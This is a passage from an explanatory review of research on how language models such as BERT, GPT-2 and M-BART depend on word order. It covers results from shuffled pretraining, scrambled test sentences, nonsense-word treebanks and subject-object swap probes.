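Sinha and colleagues also tested the natural-order model at several points during pretraining and compared it with the finished shuffled models. Its scores rose quickly in the first 20 to 25 passes through the text, but on some tasks natural word order only started to help after 30 to 50 passes.

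### Tasks where shuffling costs more

Abdou and colleagues suspected that GLUE was too easy to show what the shuffled models lacked, so they fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. The scores are accuracies, except for MultiRC, CommitmentBank and ReCoRD, which use F1, a combination of precision and recall.

| Task | What it tests | Natural-order | 4-gram-shuffled | Word-shuffled | Unigram-resampled |
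|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Questions about a paragraph | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.6 |
| COPA | Causes and effects | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun puzzles | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| CommitmentBank | Whether a writer is committed to a statement | 88.2 | 87.9 | 79.7 | 65.6 |
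| WSC | Pronoun puzzles | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ReCoRD | Filling a gap using a news article | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 31.0 |

Word shuffling lowers scores by an average of 1.75 points on MultiRC and COPA, less than on GLUE, and by an average of 8.1 points on the other six tasks. The largest drop is on ReCoRD, from 73.5 to 61.1.

The results on pronoun puzzles are the easiest to explain. Abdou and colleagues give the example *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*. To work out who *he* is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, and in English only word order shows this. Co-occurrence doesn't help, because both names fit the topic equally well. On WSC, the word-shuffled model does slightly worse than the model trained on random words. On WinoGrande, it scores 5.7 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while the natural-order model scores 12.9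 points above.

Abdou and colleagues note that WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered by algorithms to remove examples that models could solve with superficial cues. They argue that this filtering forces models to rely at least partly on word order. Filtering can't be the only reason for the larger gaps, since the drops on WSC and CommitmentBank are bigger than the one on WinoGrande.

The results for the 4-gram-shuffled model show that the tasks need different kinds of word order. On CommitmentBank, this model almost matches the natural-order model, so the order within four-word runs seems to supply nearly everything that word shuffling destroyed. On ReCoRD, it recovers only 3.5 of the 12.4 points lost to word shuffling. The rest may depend on relations between words further apart, although the natural-order model may have learned to read ordinary text better in ways that have little to do with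 syntax.

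## Scrambled sentences given to normally trained models

Shuffled pretraining requires training a new model for every kind of shuffle. Scrambling the sentences given to a model already trained on ordinary text takes much less compute, but the probing results are harder to interpret because the model has already learned English word order.

### Scoring a probe on a scrambled sentence

A random string of words has no syntax tree, so researchers take the correct tree from the original sentence and keep the same words linked after shuffling. In *dog a cat The small chased old*, the probe should still link *old* to *dog*, though they are now at opposite ends. Linked words are on average 3.3 positions apart, compared with 1.7 in the original. For a program that links each word to the next one, the only correct link would be *a–cat*, so its UUAS falls from 50% to 17%.

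Researchers also have to choose which sentences to train the probe on. If they train it on ordinary sentences and test it on scrambled ones, they can see whether the vectors still encode the tree in the usual way. If the probe still links *old* to *dog* in a scrambled sentence, the link must come from what the model or the probe has learned about the words.

A low score is ambiguous. The probe may have learned from ordinary sentences that an article belongs to a noun shortly after it. In the scrambled sentence no noun follows *The*, so this rule fails even if the vectors for *The* and *dog* still encode that the two words belong together. The vectors may also have changed in ways absent from the probe's training data.

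Training the probe on scrambled sentences as well removes both problems. Its score shows how much of the tree it can recover without word order, but that score needs a baseline. In the example, guessing from the unordered words alone gives 67% on average. For a whole treebank, the baseline could be the same probe trained on fixed word vectors such as fastText. If the probe does no better on BERT's vectors, BERT has added nothing useful.

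The original tree can also be wrong for the shuffled sentence. The same seven words could be shuffled into *a small dog chased The old cat*. A model that parsed this sentence correctly would link *small* to *dog* and *old* to *cat*, so only two of its six links would match the original tree. Random shuffles of long sentences rarely produce a grammatical sentence, but swapping two words or phrases often does.

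### How scrambling changes BERT's vectors

Researchers can also skip the probe and compare a model's vectors before and after scrambling. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, did this with BERT and four related models on sentences from the Penn Treebank. For each layer they computed

distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(Td).

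Z contains the vectors for the T words of the original sentence, each with d = 768 numbers, and Z̃ contains the vectors for the scrambled sentence. Each of the 768 numbers was standardised beforehand. P⁻¹ puts the scrambled sentence's vectors back in the original word order, so that the two vectors for *dog*, for example, are compared with each other. A distortion of 0 means the vectors did not change, and two unrelated random sets of vectors would give about 1.41 (√2).

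Alleman and colleagues first cut sentences into consecutive runs of one to seven words and shuffled the runs. Shuffling short runs changed BERT's vectors from the early layers on, while shuffling long runs left them almost unchanged until the deeper layers. They conclude that the early layers build their vectors from nearby words and that wider context matters more in later layers.

This result doesn't show whether grammar matters, so they also swapped pairs of phrases. Swapping two noun phrases in *The old dog chased a small cat into the garden* gives *a small cat chased The old dog into the garden*. For comparison, they swapped two equally long runs of words that cut across phrases, as in *The old dog cat into the chased a small garden*. Swapping whole phrases distorted the vectors less, even for words that had stayed in place.

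A model could produce this difference without any knowledge of phrases. The phrase swap leaves a normal English sentence, while the other swap creates unusual word pairs such as *dog cat* and *the chased*. A model that had learned only which words tend to follow each other would also react more strongly to the sentence with the unusual pairs.

Swapping two adjacent words gives a finer test. *Old* and *dog* belong to the same phrase, so swapping them breaks no phrase boundary. Swapping *chased* and *a* breaks one, the start of the object phrase. Swapping *dog* and *chased* breaks two, the end of the subject phrase and the start of the verb phrase. The distortion grew with the number of broken boundaries, more strongly in later layers. In untrained copies of the models, the distortion was the same in every layer and for every kind of swap, so the pattern came from training.

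Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together, which is the rival explanation for probe success in a new form. Alleman and colleagues controlled for it with pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, v) = log [p(w, v) / (p(w) p(v))],

which is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. In the last layer, swaps inside a phrase caused less distortion than swaps across a boundary, with a regression coefficient of −0.042. With PMI in the regression the coefficient was −0.031, so about three quarters of the effect remained. In the first layer it was close to zero and no longer significant.

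The control supports their conclusion that phrase structure matters to BERT beyond co-occurrence, but it isn't conclusive because PMI covers only the two swapped words. Swapping *dog* and *chased* also creates the adjacent pairs *old chased* and *dog a*, and a model could be sensitive to those without representing phrases.

The effect of phrase boundaries was largest in the last three or four layers. Probes usually find syntax most easily in the middle layers, which was the most common result among 56 studies that Graichen and colleagues collected. These findings may be compatible, because distortion measures how much the vectors change, while a probe's score measures how easily a classifier can read the tree from them. A later layer could react more strongly to a broken phrase and still encode the tree in a form that is harder to read.

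### Syntax trees from scrambled sentences

To check whether distortion affects linguistic information, Alleman and colleagues trained three linear probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences with two adjacent words swapped. One probe predicted parts of speech, and another predicted the label of a larger phrase containing the word. The third was a version of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe that reconstructs distances in a phrase-structure tree instead of a dependency tree. For each correct answer y, they measured the loss as

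log p(y | x) − log p(y | x̃),

where x stands for the original vectors and x̃ for the vectors after the swap. If a probe gives the correct part of speech a probability of 0.9 before the swap and 0.6 after it, the loss is 0.41.

Across 600 test sentences, distortion had little effect on the part-of-speech probe. The structural probe consistently performed worse as distortion increased, and its performance fell most steeply for swaps that broke several phrase boundaries. Distortion thus affects the directions in the vectors that the probe uses to recover the tree. Alleman and colleagues report these results only as plots, without attachment scores.

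Part of the drop in score may come from which tree is counted as correct. Swapping *dog* and *chased* gives *The old chased dog a small cat*, in which *chased* could be an adjective describing the dog. A model that parsed the new string this way would represent a sensible structure but still score lower.

Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, tested full shuffling, in English, Swedish and Russian. They used multilingual BERT and the part of M-BART that reads the input. M-BART is a multilingual model that learns to reconstruct damaged text. They built three sets of 10,000 sentence pairs for each language:

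- In the phrase set, they reversed words within a phrase, as in *He did not go school to yesterday*.
- In the clause set, they moved whole branches of the dependency tree around the root, which can turn *He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected* into *That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her*.
- In the random set, they shuffled all the words.

They trained no probe, so the results could not depend on a probe's training sentences. For each attention head, they computed the tree that connects the words with the strongest attention weights, giving the algorithm the correct root. They also used the method from *Perturbed Masking*, which measures how much hiding one word affects the prediction of another. For each pair of original and scrambled sentences, they subtracted the scrambled sentence's UUAS from the original's.

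The difference was close to zero for the phrase and clause sets and larger for full shuffling. In one English example, *Iyassu stoned me with gold*, shuffling lowered the UUAS of one attention head by 33 points. Taktasheva and colleagues conclude that the models are hardly sensitive to small changes in word order but are sensitive to scrambling of the whole sentence.

Small differences between original and scrambled sentences mean little if the trees were poor to begin with. The reported UUAS values, which cover both kinds of sentence, run from 20% to 42% for attention and from 22% to 54% for the masking method, while linking neighbouring words gives 50% on the dog-and-cat sentence. Many attention heads have nothing to do with syntax, so scrambling has little syntactic structure to destroy in them. On most of the sets, M-BART produced better trees from scrambled Swedish sentences than from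 the originals, which is more likely a sign of noisy trees than of robust syntax.

They also replaced the models' position embeddings with random ones or zeros, found that the differences changed only slightly, and concluded that the models barely use position to build syntax trees. The zero setting can't support that conclusion, because a model without position embeddings can't tell the original sentence from the scrambled one. The two trees should therefore be identical and the difference zero, however good or bad the trees are. Comparing the UUAS on ordinary sentences with and without position embeddings would have been a better test.

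Neither study reports an attachment score for a trained dependency probe on fully shuffled sentences, which would be the closest counterpart to the parsing scores of the models pretrained on shuffled text.

### How much the words reveal without their order

Other experiments measure how much a model can still do with scrambled text. Taktasheva and colleagues borrowed two measures from Hessel and Schofield's *How effective is BERT without word ordering?* (2021). One compares a word's vector in the original sentence with its vector in the scrambled one, and the other compares which words it attends to in each. In both models, scrambling affected the upper layers more, but the vectors remained similar to those for the original sentences.

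Similar vectors don't guarantee that a model can use them. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this with GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones. They gave it 50 tokens of context but treated the order of the last n as unknown. For every possible order π of these tokens, they computed GPT-2's prediction and combined the results:

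p(next | C, B) = Σ_π p(π | C, B) p(next | π, C, B).

C is the earlier context, which keeps its order, and B is the unordered set of the last n tokens. They weighted the orders in two ways. In the "random" version, every order counts equally, while in the "weighted" version, an order counts more if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. The table shows how often the top prediction was the correct next token.

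| Tokens with unknown order | Random | Weighted | True order ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing scrambled) | 38.1% | 38.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 38.1% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 37.3% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 36.3% | 83.0% |

When seven tokens are scrambled, GPT-2 loses more than half of its accuracy if it gets no help with the order, but less than two points if it can compare the possible orders. The seven tokens therefore still contain nearly everything GPT-2 needs, but it can't use this information when they arrive in a random order.

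The weighted results are probably somewhat optimistic. The test text came from a recreated version of GPT-2's training data, so the model may have seen some of the passages. The other 43 tokens were also in their normal order, which makes it easier to guess how the sentence continues.

The effect of scrambling also depends on where it happens. Whitammer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Khandelwal and colleagues in which the order of distant words had little effect on next-word prediction, but they found a strong effect for recent words in their own experiments. This may be why later papers describe the findings of *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) differently. Taktasheva and colleagues list it among studies in which shuffling had little or no effect, while a 2026 paper by Feldman, Barak and Peng cites it as showing sharp drops in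 performance.

### Language tasks and missing words

Several 2021 papers, including *UnNatural Language Inference* and work by Pham and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, reported that models fine-tuned on language tasks often perform well on scrambled sentences. Whitammer and colleagues summarise this work as showing that performance on GLUE is surprisingly insensitive to word order.

Their own figures are less extreme. They fine-tuned BERT on ordinary examples and then tested it on original sentences, randomly ordered sentences, and sentences whose order a search algorithm had tried to restore. The scores are accuracies averaged over 32 runs, except for CoLA, where 0 is chance level.

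| Task | Original order | Random order | Restored order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| QNLI | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| QQP | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| RTE | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| CoLA | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

Scrambling lowers scores by 8 to 18 points on the first six tasks. On MNLI, BERT still gets 65.5% with its input in random order, about twice what it would get by guessing among the three possible answers. On CoLA, the grammaticality task, it does no better than chance. Taktasheva and colleagues also cite two studies of question answering in which shuffling the fine-tuning data lowered BERT's scores by up to 22%.

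The drop is far larger when a model has to fill in a missing word. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, in five languages. They hid one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each sentence, scrambled the sentence and counted how often the model restored the exact word. Each score is based on about 300 sentences and averaged over three runs.

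The sentences were scrambled in three ways. Full scrambling moves all words. Partial scrambling moves only nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and leaves words like *the* in place. The third version swaps each head with one of its dependents. The table gives the results for multilingual BERT.

| Language | Original | Full | Partial | Head and dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 6.0% |
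| Chinese | 44.3% | 2.3% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| German | 14.3% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 25.1% | 1.3% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| Russian | 27.6% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 6.3% |

XLM-R did better on ordinary text in every language except Chinese, with scores between 29% and 34%, but full scrambling lowered its scores to between 0.6% and 2.5%. Allowing five guesses didn't help much, since the right word was among the top five in at most 6.7% of fully scrambled sentences for any language or model.

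In English, partial scrambling moved only 16% of the words, but multilingual BERT lost 44% of its correct answers. Russian marks the roles of nouns with case endings, which survive scrambling, yet the score for Russian fell as close to zero as those for the other languages. To see how much the endings contribute, Feldman and colleagues also reduced every word to its dictionary form. This lowered the scores in Russian, German, Spanish and English, so the models use the endings, but not well enough to make up for the lost word order.

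These results are compatible with the GLUE results because the two tests require very different amounts of information. Suppose a model must decide whether *The old dog chased a small cat* implies *An animar was moving*. The words *dog* and *chased* are enough in any order, and the model has only three answers to choose from. To fill the gap in *dog a cat The small ___ old*, it must pick *chased* from a vocabulary of thousands. The gap follows *small*, where English normally has a noun, so the word order makes the model less likely to predict *chased*.

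Fine-tuning also affects how models handle scrambled sentences. The GLUE models learned from thousands of examples which words go with which answer, and they could still use those associations when the words were shuffled. Feldman and colleagues used models without fine-tuning, and they caution that their results may not predict how a fine-tuned model behaves. Their scrambling also removes word-order information and makes the sentences ungrammatical, so the test can't separate the effect of losing that information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

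A probe for syntax trees falls between the two tests. For each word, it has to choose a head from the other words in the sentence. There are often fewer than 20 of these, and part of speech rules out most of them. A probe could therefore still score fairly high on scrambled input even if the model's predictions became much less accurate, especially if the probe was trained on scrambled sentences.

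### Could the model restore the original order?

If a probe found good trees in scrambled input, that alone would not show that word identity and co-occurrence are enough for it to succeed. A capable model might have recovered the original order from the words and represented the syntax of the restored sentence. The probe would then be detecting real syntax, even though the input had none.

The dog-and-cat sentence is a hard case for such a model. Its seven words can form about a dozen ordinary subject-verb-object sentences, such as *The small old cat chased a dog*. Only the original and the version with subject and object swapped have the original's links. Most real sentences contain more specific words, which leave fewer plausible orders.

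Whitammer and colleagues measured how often the original word order can be recovered. Their algorithm, IBIS, starts from a random order, cuts the sentence into pieces, rearranges them and keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. It repeats this until it stops finding improvements. They scored the results with BLEU, where 100 is a perfect match. On Penn Treebank sentences, which average 23 words, IBIS reached 50 with the small version of GPT-2 and 54.6 with the best of five versions.

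Shorter sentences were easier to restore. On Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, BLEU was 77 for those with five to nine words and 31 for those with 40 to 49. Three people compared 250 of these restored sentences with the originals. Only 47 were identical, but for sentences with fewer than 20 words, they judged more than half to be identical or similar in meaning.

Weak search isn't the main cause of the remaining errors, since GPT-2 assigned the restored Penn Treebank sentences slightly higher probability on average than the originals. Some fluent restorations also got the relations between words wrong. For example, a sentence about an essay in which Mao Zedong developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin became one about an essay by Marx and Lenin that developed a thesis of Mao's. A parse tree for the restored sentence would attach some names to the wrong nouns.

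IBIS also uses far more computation than a probe normally examines. It had GPT-2 score 67 million strings to restore 2,416 sentences, or about 28,000 per sentence, whereas a probe reads the vectors that a model computes in a single pass. Even if a search can recover the word order, BERT may not recover it in its 12 layers.

The GLUE results suggest that BERT mostly doesn't restore the order of scrambled sentences internally. Restoring the order with IBIS raised its accuracy on MNLI from 65.5% to 79.4% and its CoLA score from 0.4 to 39.2. These gains would have been small if BERT had already restored the order itself. The near-zero scores for missing words are further evidence that it doesn't. If BERT were repairing the order, the vectors for a scrambled sentence should also move closer to those of the original in later layers, but Alleman and colleagues found that they moved further away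 for swaps across phrase boundaries.

Taktasheva and colleagues attribute M-BART's smaller differences to a training task in which it reconstructs shuffled text. But that task shuffles whole sentences within a passage, which gives M-BART little practice in reordering the words of a single sentence, so it may not be a better candidate.

Larger and newer models could be better at this. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked 12 large language models to restore 3,543 scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They chose fixed expressions because each has only one correct order, while a scrambled sentence often has several acceptable ones. Four characters can be arranged in 24 orders, so each expression has 23 scrambled versions, for a total of 81,489 inputs. Picking an order at random would be right about 4% of the time.

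Without intermediate reasoning, the best model restored 31% of the expressions, and GPT-4o restored 23%. The average was 25% for simplified Chinese and under 6% for Korean, where a single written syllable reveals less about the meaning. People restored between 47% and 89%, depending on the script. The models often explained a scrambled expression's meaning correctly but got its order wrong.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped some of them but not all. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 20% to 62%, while Qwen-3-8B's fell from 16% to 13%. Step-by-step reasoning resembles the search in IBIS, since the model can write down an order, check it and try another. A probe on the scrambled input would read the vectors before this reasoning begins.

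Idioms are a limited substitute for sentences because a model may have memorized an idiom, and Kang and colleagues found that common expressions were easier to restore. The models they tested date from before February 2026, so current ones may do better. A model could also fail to write out the right order even though its vectors contain much of the structure.

A more direct check would be to train a probe on scrambled sentences to predict each word's position in the original sentence. If that probe failed at every layer while a syntactic probe still found most of the links, restored word order could not explain the syntactic probe's score.

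## Nonsense words and swapped subjects and objects

Shuffling experiments show how much of a tree a probe can find without word order, but they don't show whether the probe, or the model it reads, ignores word order when it is available. In most sentences the order and the meaning of the words point to the same tree, so a system that uses both does almost as well with only one.

A reader given the words *chef*, *chopped* and *onion* can tell who did the chopping without knowing their order. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) cites an experiment in which people successfully identified which of two nouns was the subject of a simple sentence, in both English and Russian, without seeing its word order or context. Most probing studies use sentences of this kind, in which word order adds little to what the words already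 reveal.

Researchers have tried to separate word order from word meaning in two ways. One is to put nonsense words into a sentence but keep its grammar, so that meaning gives no help. The other is to swap the subject and object, as in *The onion chopped the chef*, so that meaning suggests the wrong subject.

### Sentences made of invented words

Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, from 1957, is grammatical although it makes no sense. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* goes a step further and tests probes on words that have no meaning at all, like the *slithy toves* in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built their sentences as follows:

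1. They started from a database of 358,534 one-syllable pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing, and used a small subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility.
2. They added regular English endings by rule. This gave them 1,361 different words, or 2,377 when a word counts once for each grammatical form it can represent.
3. In the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, they replaced a word whenever they had a pseudoword with the same detailed part of speech, such as "plural noun".
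4. They kept the original tree as the correct answer.

*The old dog chases a small cat* might become *The brisp drell flomes a plisk snave*. A reader can still draw the syntax tree, because the articles, the ending of *flomes* and the word order are intact.

They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which learns to predict every distance in the tree. The other, the perceptron probe, also predicts distances but is trained only to get the minimum spanning tree right. As long as *small* ends up linked to *cat*, the exact distance between them doesn't matter. If the probes rely only on syntax, they should score the same on both versions.

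The models were large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each one, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried every fourth layer and kept the best. They compared the results with four baselines:

- the model's own vectors at layer 0, which reflect a word and its position but none of the other words
- fastText word vectors combined with BERT's position embeddings
- a program that links each word to the next
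- a program that looks only at the length of the sentence and returns the tree built from the most common links in training sentences of that length

The last two never look at the words, so they score the same on ordinary and nonsense sentences.

### How much of the lead survived

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the nonsense sentences. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fastText with positions.

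This baseline includes word positions, unlike the fixed word vectors of Pimentel and colleagues, so positions can't explain BERT's lead. BERT's vectors must therefore contain useful information about the surrounding words, although this could be as simple as whether the previous word was an article.

The results were worse for the structural probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 if the probe orders all pairs of words correctly from nearest to farthest. BERT's lead over the program that knows only the sentence length fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of the program that links neighbours.

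These percentages look large partly because the leads were small. Even on ordinary English, BERT was only 0.078 ahead of a program that gets no words as input. On this measure, the structural probe scores a language model only slightly higher than a good guess about where links usually fall, with or without nonsense words.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning to find trees, and that nobody should cite such probes as evidence about syntax. They draw no conclusion about the models, because the probes may be at fault. They also doubt that an excellent score on nonsense would prove much, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the annotation scheme's 36 relation labels raises the number to just over a billion, which makes a correct guess far less likely.

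### Missing syntax or unfamiliar strings

Something other than reliance on meaning could explain the 15.4-point fall. The probes had never seen pseudowords in training, and the vectors may have changed simply because the text was strange. Tests on scrambled input have the same weakness. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few pseudowords for that.

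Subwords make the problem worse, because the models probably split many of the pseudowords. When a model split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector of the first piece. If *flomes* is split into *fl*, *ome* and *s*, the probe gets only the vector for *fl*, and the ending that suggests a verb is in another piece.

The vector for *fl* can include information from the *s* that follows in BERT, but not in GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. This may partly explain why GPT-2 dropped below the baselines, though the paper doesn't test it. Averaging the vectors of all the pieces, as other studies do, would have given the probe information about the endings.

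Pseudowords also remove some syntactic information. English speakers know that *sleep* usually has no object and *put* needs one, and this helps them parse a sentence. Nobody knows how many objects *flome* takes, so a model could be very good at English syntax and still do worse on *flome* than on *chase*.

### Nonsense made from real words

Using real words in senseless combinations avoids most of these problems. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, replaced words in the Penn Treebank with others that occur with the same part of speech, the same relation to their head and the same kinds of dependents. They made one version with a third of the words replaced and another with two thirds.

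They probed for phrase-structure trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. Linear classifiers received the vectors of two neighbouring words and predicted the smallest phrase that contains both. This is the noun phrase *The old dog* for *old* and *dog*, the verb phrase for *chased* and *a*, and the whole sentence for *dog* and *chased*. Two more classifiers predicted how deep each of these phrases lies in the tree and whether a word forms a phrase by itself. Together, these predictions determine the full tree.

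The table gives the F1 score, which compares the predicted phrases and their labels with the correct ones. "Nonsense" is the version with two thirds of the words replaced. The random baseline keeps BERT's input embeddings but has random values in all its layers.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa | BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| Nonsense | Original | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |
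| Nonsense | Nonsense | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

When the probe is trained and tested on nonsense, BERT loses 10.8 points and the random model loses 6.7. BERT's lead over the random model shrinks from 29.1 to 24.9 points, so BERT keeps 86% of it. Most of what pretraining adds for this probe therefore doesn't depend on sentences making sense.

Some of the remaining loss probably comes from bad grammar. One altered sentence begins with the ungrammatical *Tata Helpern s chairman plus*, though its ending, *Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group*, is grammatical nonsense. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may have lowered the scores. They also replaced words such as *of* and *is*, which carry much of the information about structure.

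They also claim that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. When they ranked neurons by how useful they were to a probe, the top 10% for the original text and the top 10% for the nonsense text shared only 20.7% of their neurons. But probes did almost as well with randomly chosen neurons as with the top-ranked ones. If many sets of neurons work about equally well, two probes can use different sets even if the model doesn't have separate neurons for syntax and meaning.

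*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, from largely the same team, improves the method by replacing only content words, adjusting word forms to fit, and correcting details such as *an* before a consonant. Trained speakers of each language checked samples, and the researchers revised their rules in response. Annotators then judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for sentences made with Gulordava and colleagues' simpler method. For French, the figures were 87% and 0%, although that sample had only 30 sentences.

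The researchers trained a probe called DepProbe on ordinary sentences and tested it on ordinary and nonsense ones. DepProbe combines a distance measure like Hewitt and Manning's with a classifier for relation labels, so it produces directed trees. The table gives the UAS on ordinary sentences and the points lost on nonsense. mGPT is a multilingual model that predicts the next word.

| Language | Multilingual BERT, ordinary | Points lost | mGPT, ordinary | Points lost |
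|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2, which had learned mainly from English, both lost 3.6 points. All of these English figures come from the treebank that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used, where nonsense words led to a fall of 15.4 points. The two experiments used different probes, scores and model sizes, so the falls can't be compared precisely. But both experiments make the meaning of a sentence useless, and the fall is about four times as large when the words are unknown. A good part of the 15.4 points therefore probably reflects unfamiliar strings, missing endings and unknown verbs rather than lost meaning.

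A side experiment in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* supports the point about verbs. The probe did worse when the researchers chose replacements by part of speech alone, which can put *sleep* where *chase* had been. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) applies word replacement to C4, a large collection of web text. It shuffles the content words of each document, but only among words with the same detailed tag, so a plural noun always replaces a plural noun. This is almost the reverse of word-order shuffling, since it keeps the sentence structure and breaks up the words that belong together. But matching tags doesn't ensure that a verb gets the right number of objects, which raises a doubt about the paper's claim that the method guarantees well-formed sentences.

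The small losses on nonsense sentences made of real words count against the simplest form of the rival explanation, at least for normally trained models. A probe that linked *old* to *dog* mainly because the two words often occur together should fail when *old* stands next to a noun it never describes, but the probes mostly succeed. The nonsense sentences keep their word order, however, so a probe could still combine parts of speech with positions. On the score that also counts relation labels, probes do at least 15.9 points better with trained models than with randomised ones, which suggests that pretraining contributes a good deal. But *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* cautions that a supervised probe doesn't necessarily decode generalisations that the model has learned.

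### A probe for subjects and objects

Attachment scores don't measure whether a noun is the subject or the object of its verb, but Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe is a small neural network with 64 hidden units that classifies a noun from its vector alone. The training set had 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer of BERT and GPT-2, and one for the word embeddings without positions.

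They used this last probe to sort the test nouns. It has no information about the sentence, so it can only predict the role a word usually has. *Chef* is likely to be a subject and *onion* an object, because people do things more often than vegetables do. They called an example prototypical if the prediction was right and non-prototypical if it was wrong, as for *onion* in *The onion made the chef cry*.

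On the prototypical examples, accuracy was high from layer 0 onward. On the non-prototypical examples, the probe in early layers mostly predicted a noun's usual role rather than its actual one. Accuracy rose gradually through the first half of BERT, and the probe could reliably identify the actual role only after the middle layers. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The paper gives these results as curves, without exact numbers for each layer.

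Accuracy starts low partly by definition. The non-prototypical examples are exactly those that the word-embedding probe got wrong, so its accuracy on them is zero. The important result is that accuracy recovers in later layers, even though most of the training examples were prototypical, which made word identity a useful cue for the probe.

Prototypical examples also make up the large majority of any ordinary text, so an average over all examples is high at every layer and hides the change between early and late layers.

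### Swapping the nouns

Natural sentences with unusual subjects still contain other clues to which noun is the subject. In *The onion made the chef cry*, the word *cry* suggests that the chef didn't do the making. Papadimitriou and colleagues removed such clues by testing pairs of sentences with the same words. They searched treebanks for verbs whose subject and object were both singular nouns or both plural nouns, and swapped the two. One result is *A hand raises her girl*.

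If BERT represented only which words share a sentence, the probe would give *onion* the same role in both versions of the chef sentence and be right about only one. But in the higher layers, the probes classified both versions with high accuracy, so word order must have changed the vectors enough to override the roles the words usually have.

This argument is stronger for BERT than for GPT-2. BERT processes the whole sentence, so it gets the same set of words in both versions. GPT-2's vector for a noun reflects only that noun and the words before it. In *The onion chopped the chef*, no verb comes before *onion*, but in the original sentence *chopped* does. GPT-2 could therefore tell the two cases apart by whether a verb has appeared, without using the order of the preceding words.

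The probe might also have learned a crude rule such as "nouns near the start of a sentence are subjects". To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Words that came early in a sentence still came early, but their exact order was lost. Accuracy fell to about chance on non-prototypical examples but stayed steady on prototypical ones, where the words alone were enough to tell subjects from objects.

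They conclude that rough position can't explain their result. In short sentences, though, the control can reverse the two nouns as well as removing fine detail. *The onion chopped the chef* can become *The chopped chef onion the*, which puts *chef* before *onion* even though no word has moved more than two places. The control would be cleaner if it kept the two nouns in their original order and scrambled only the words around them.

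This probe is less able than a parsing probe to infer syntactic relations itself. Its input is a single noun's vector, so that vector must already encode the noun's relation to its verb. In BERT's early layers it mostly doesn't, but by the later layers attention has added this information.

### Tests on larger models

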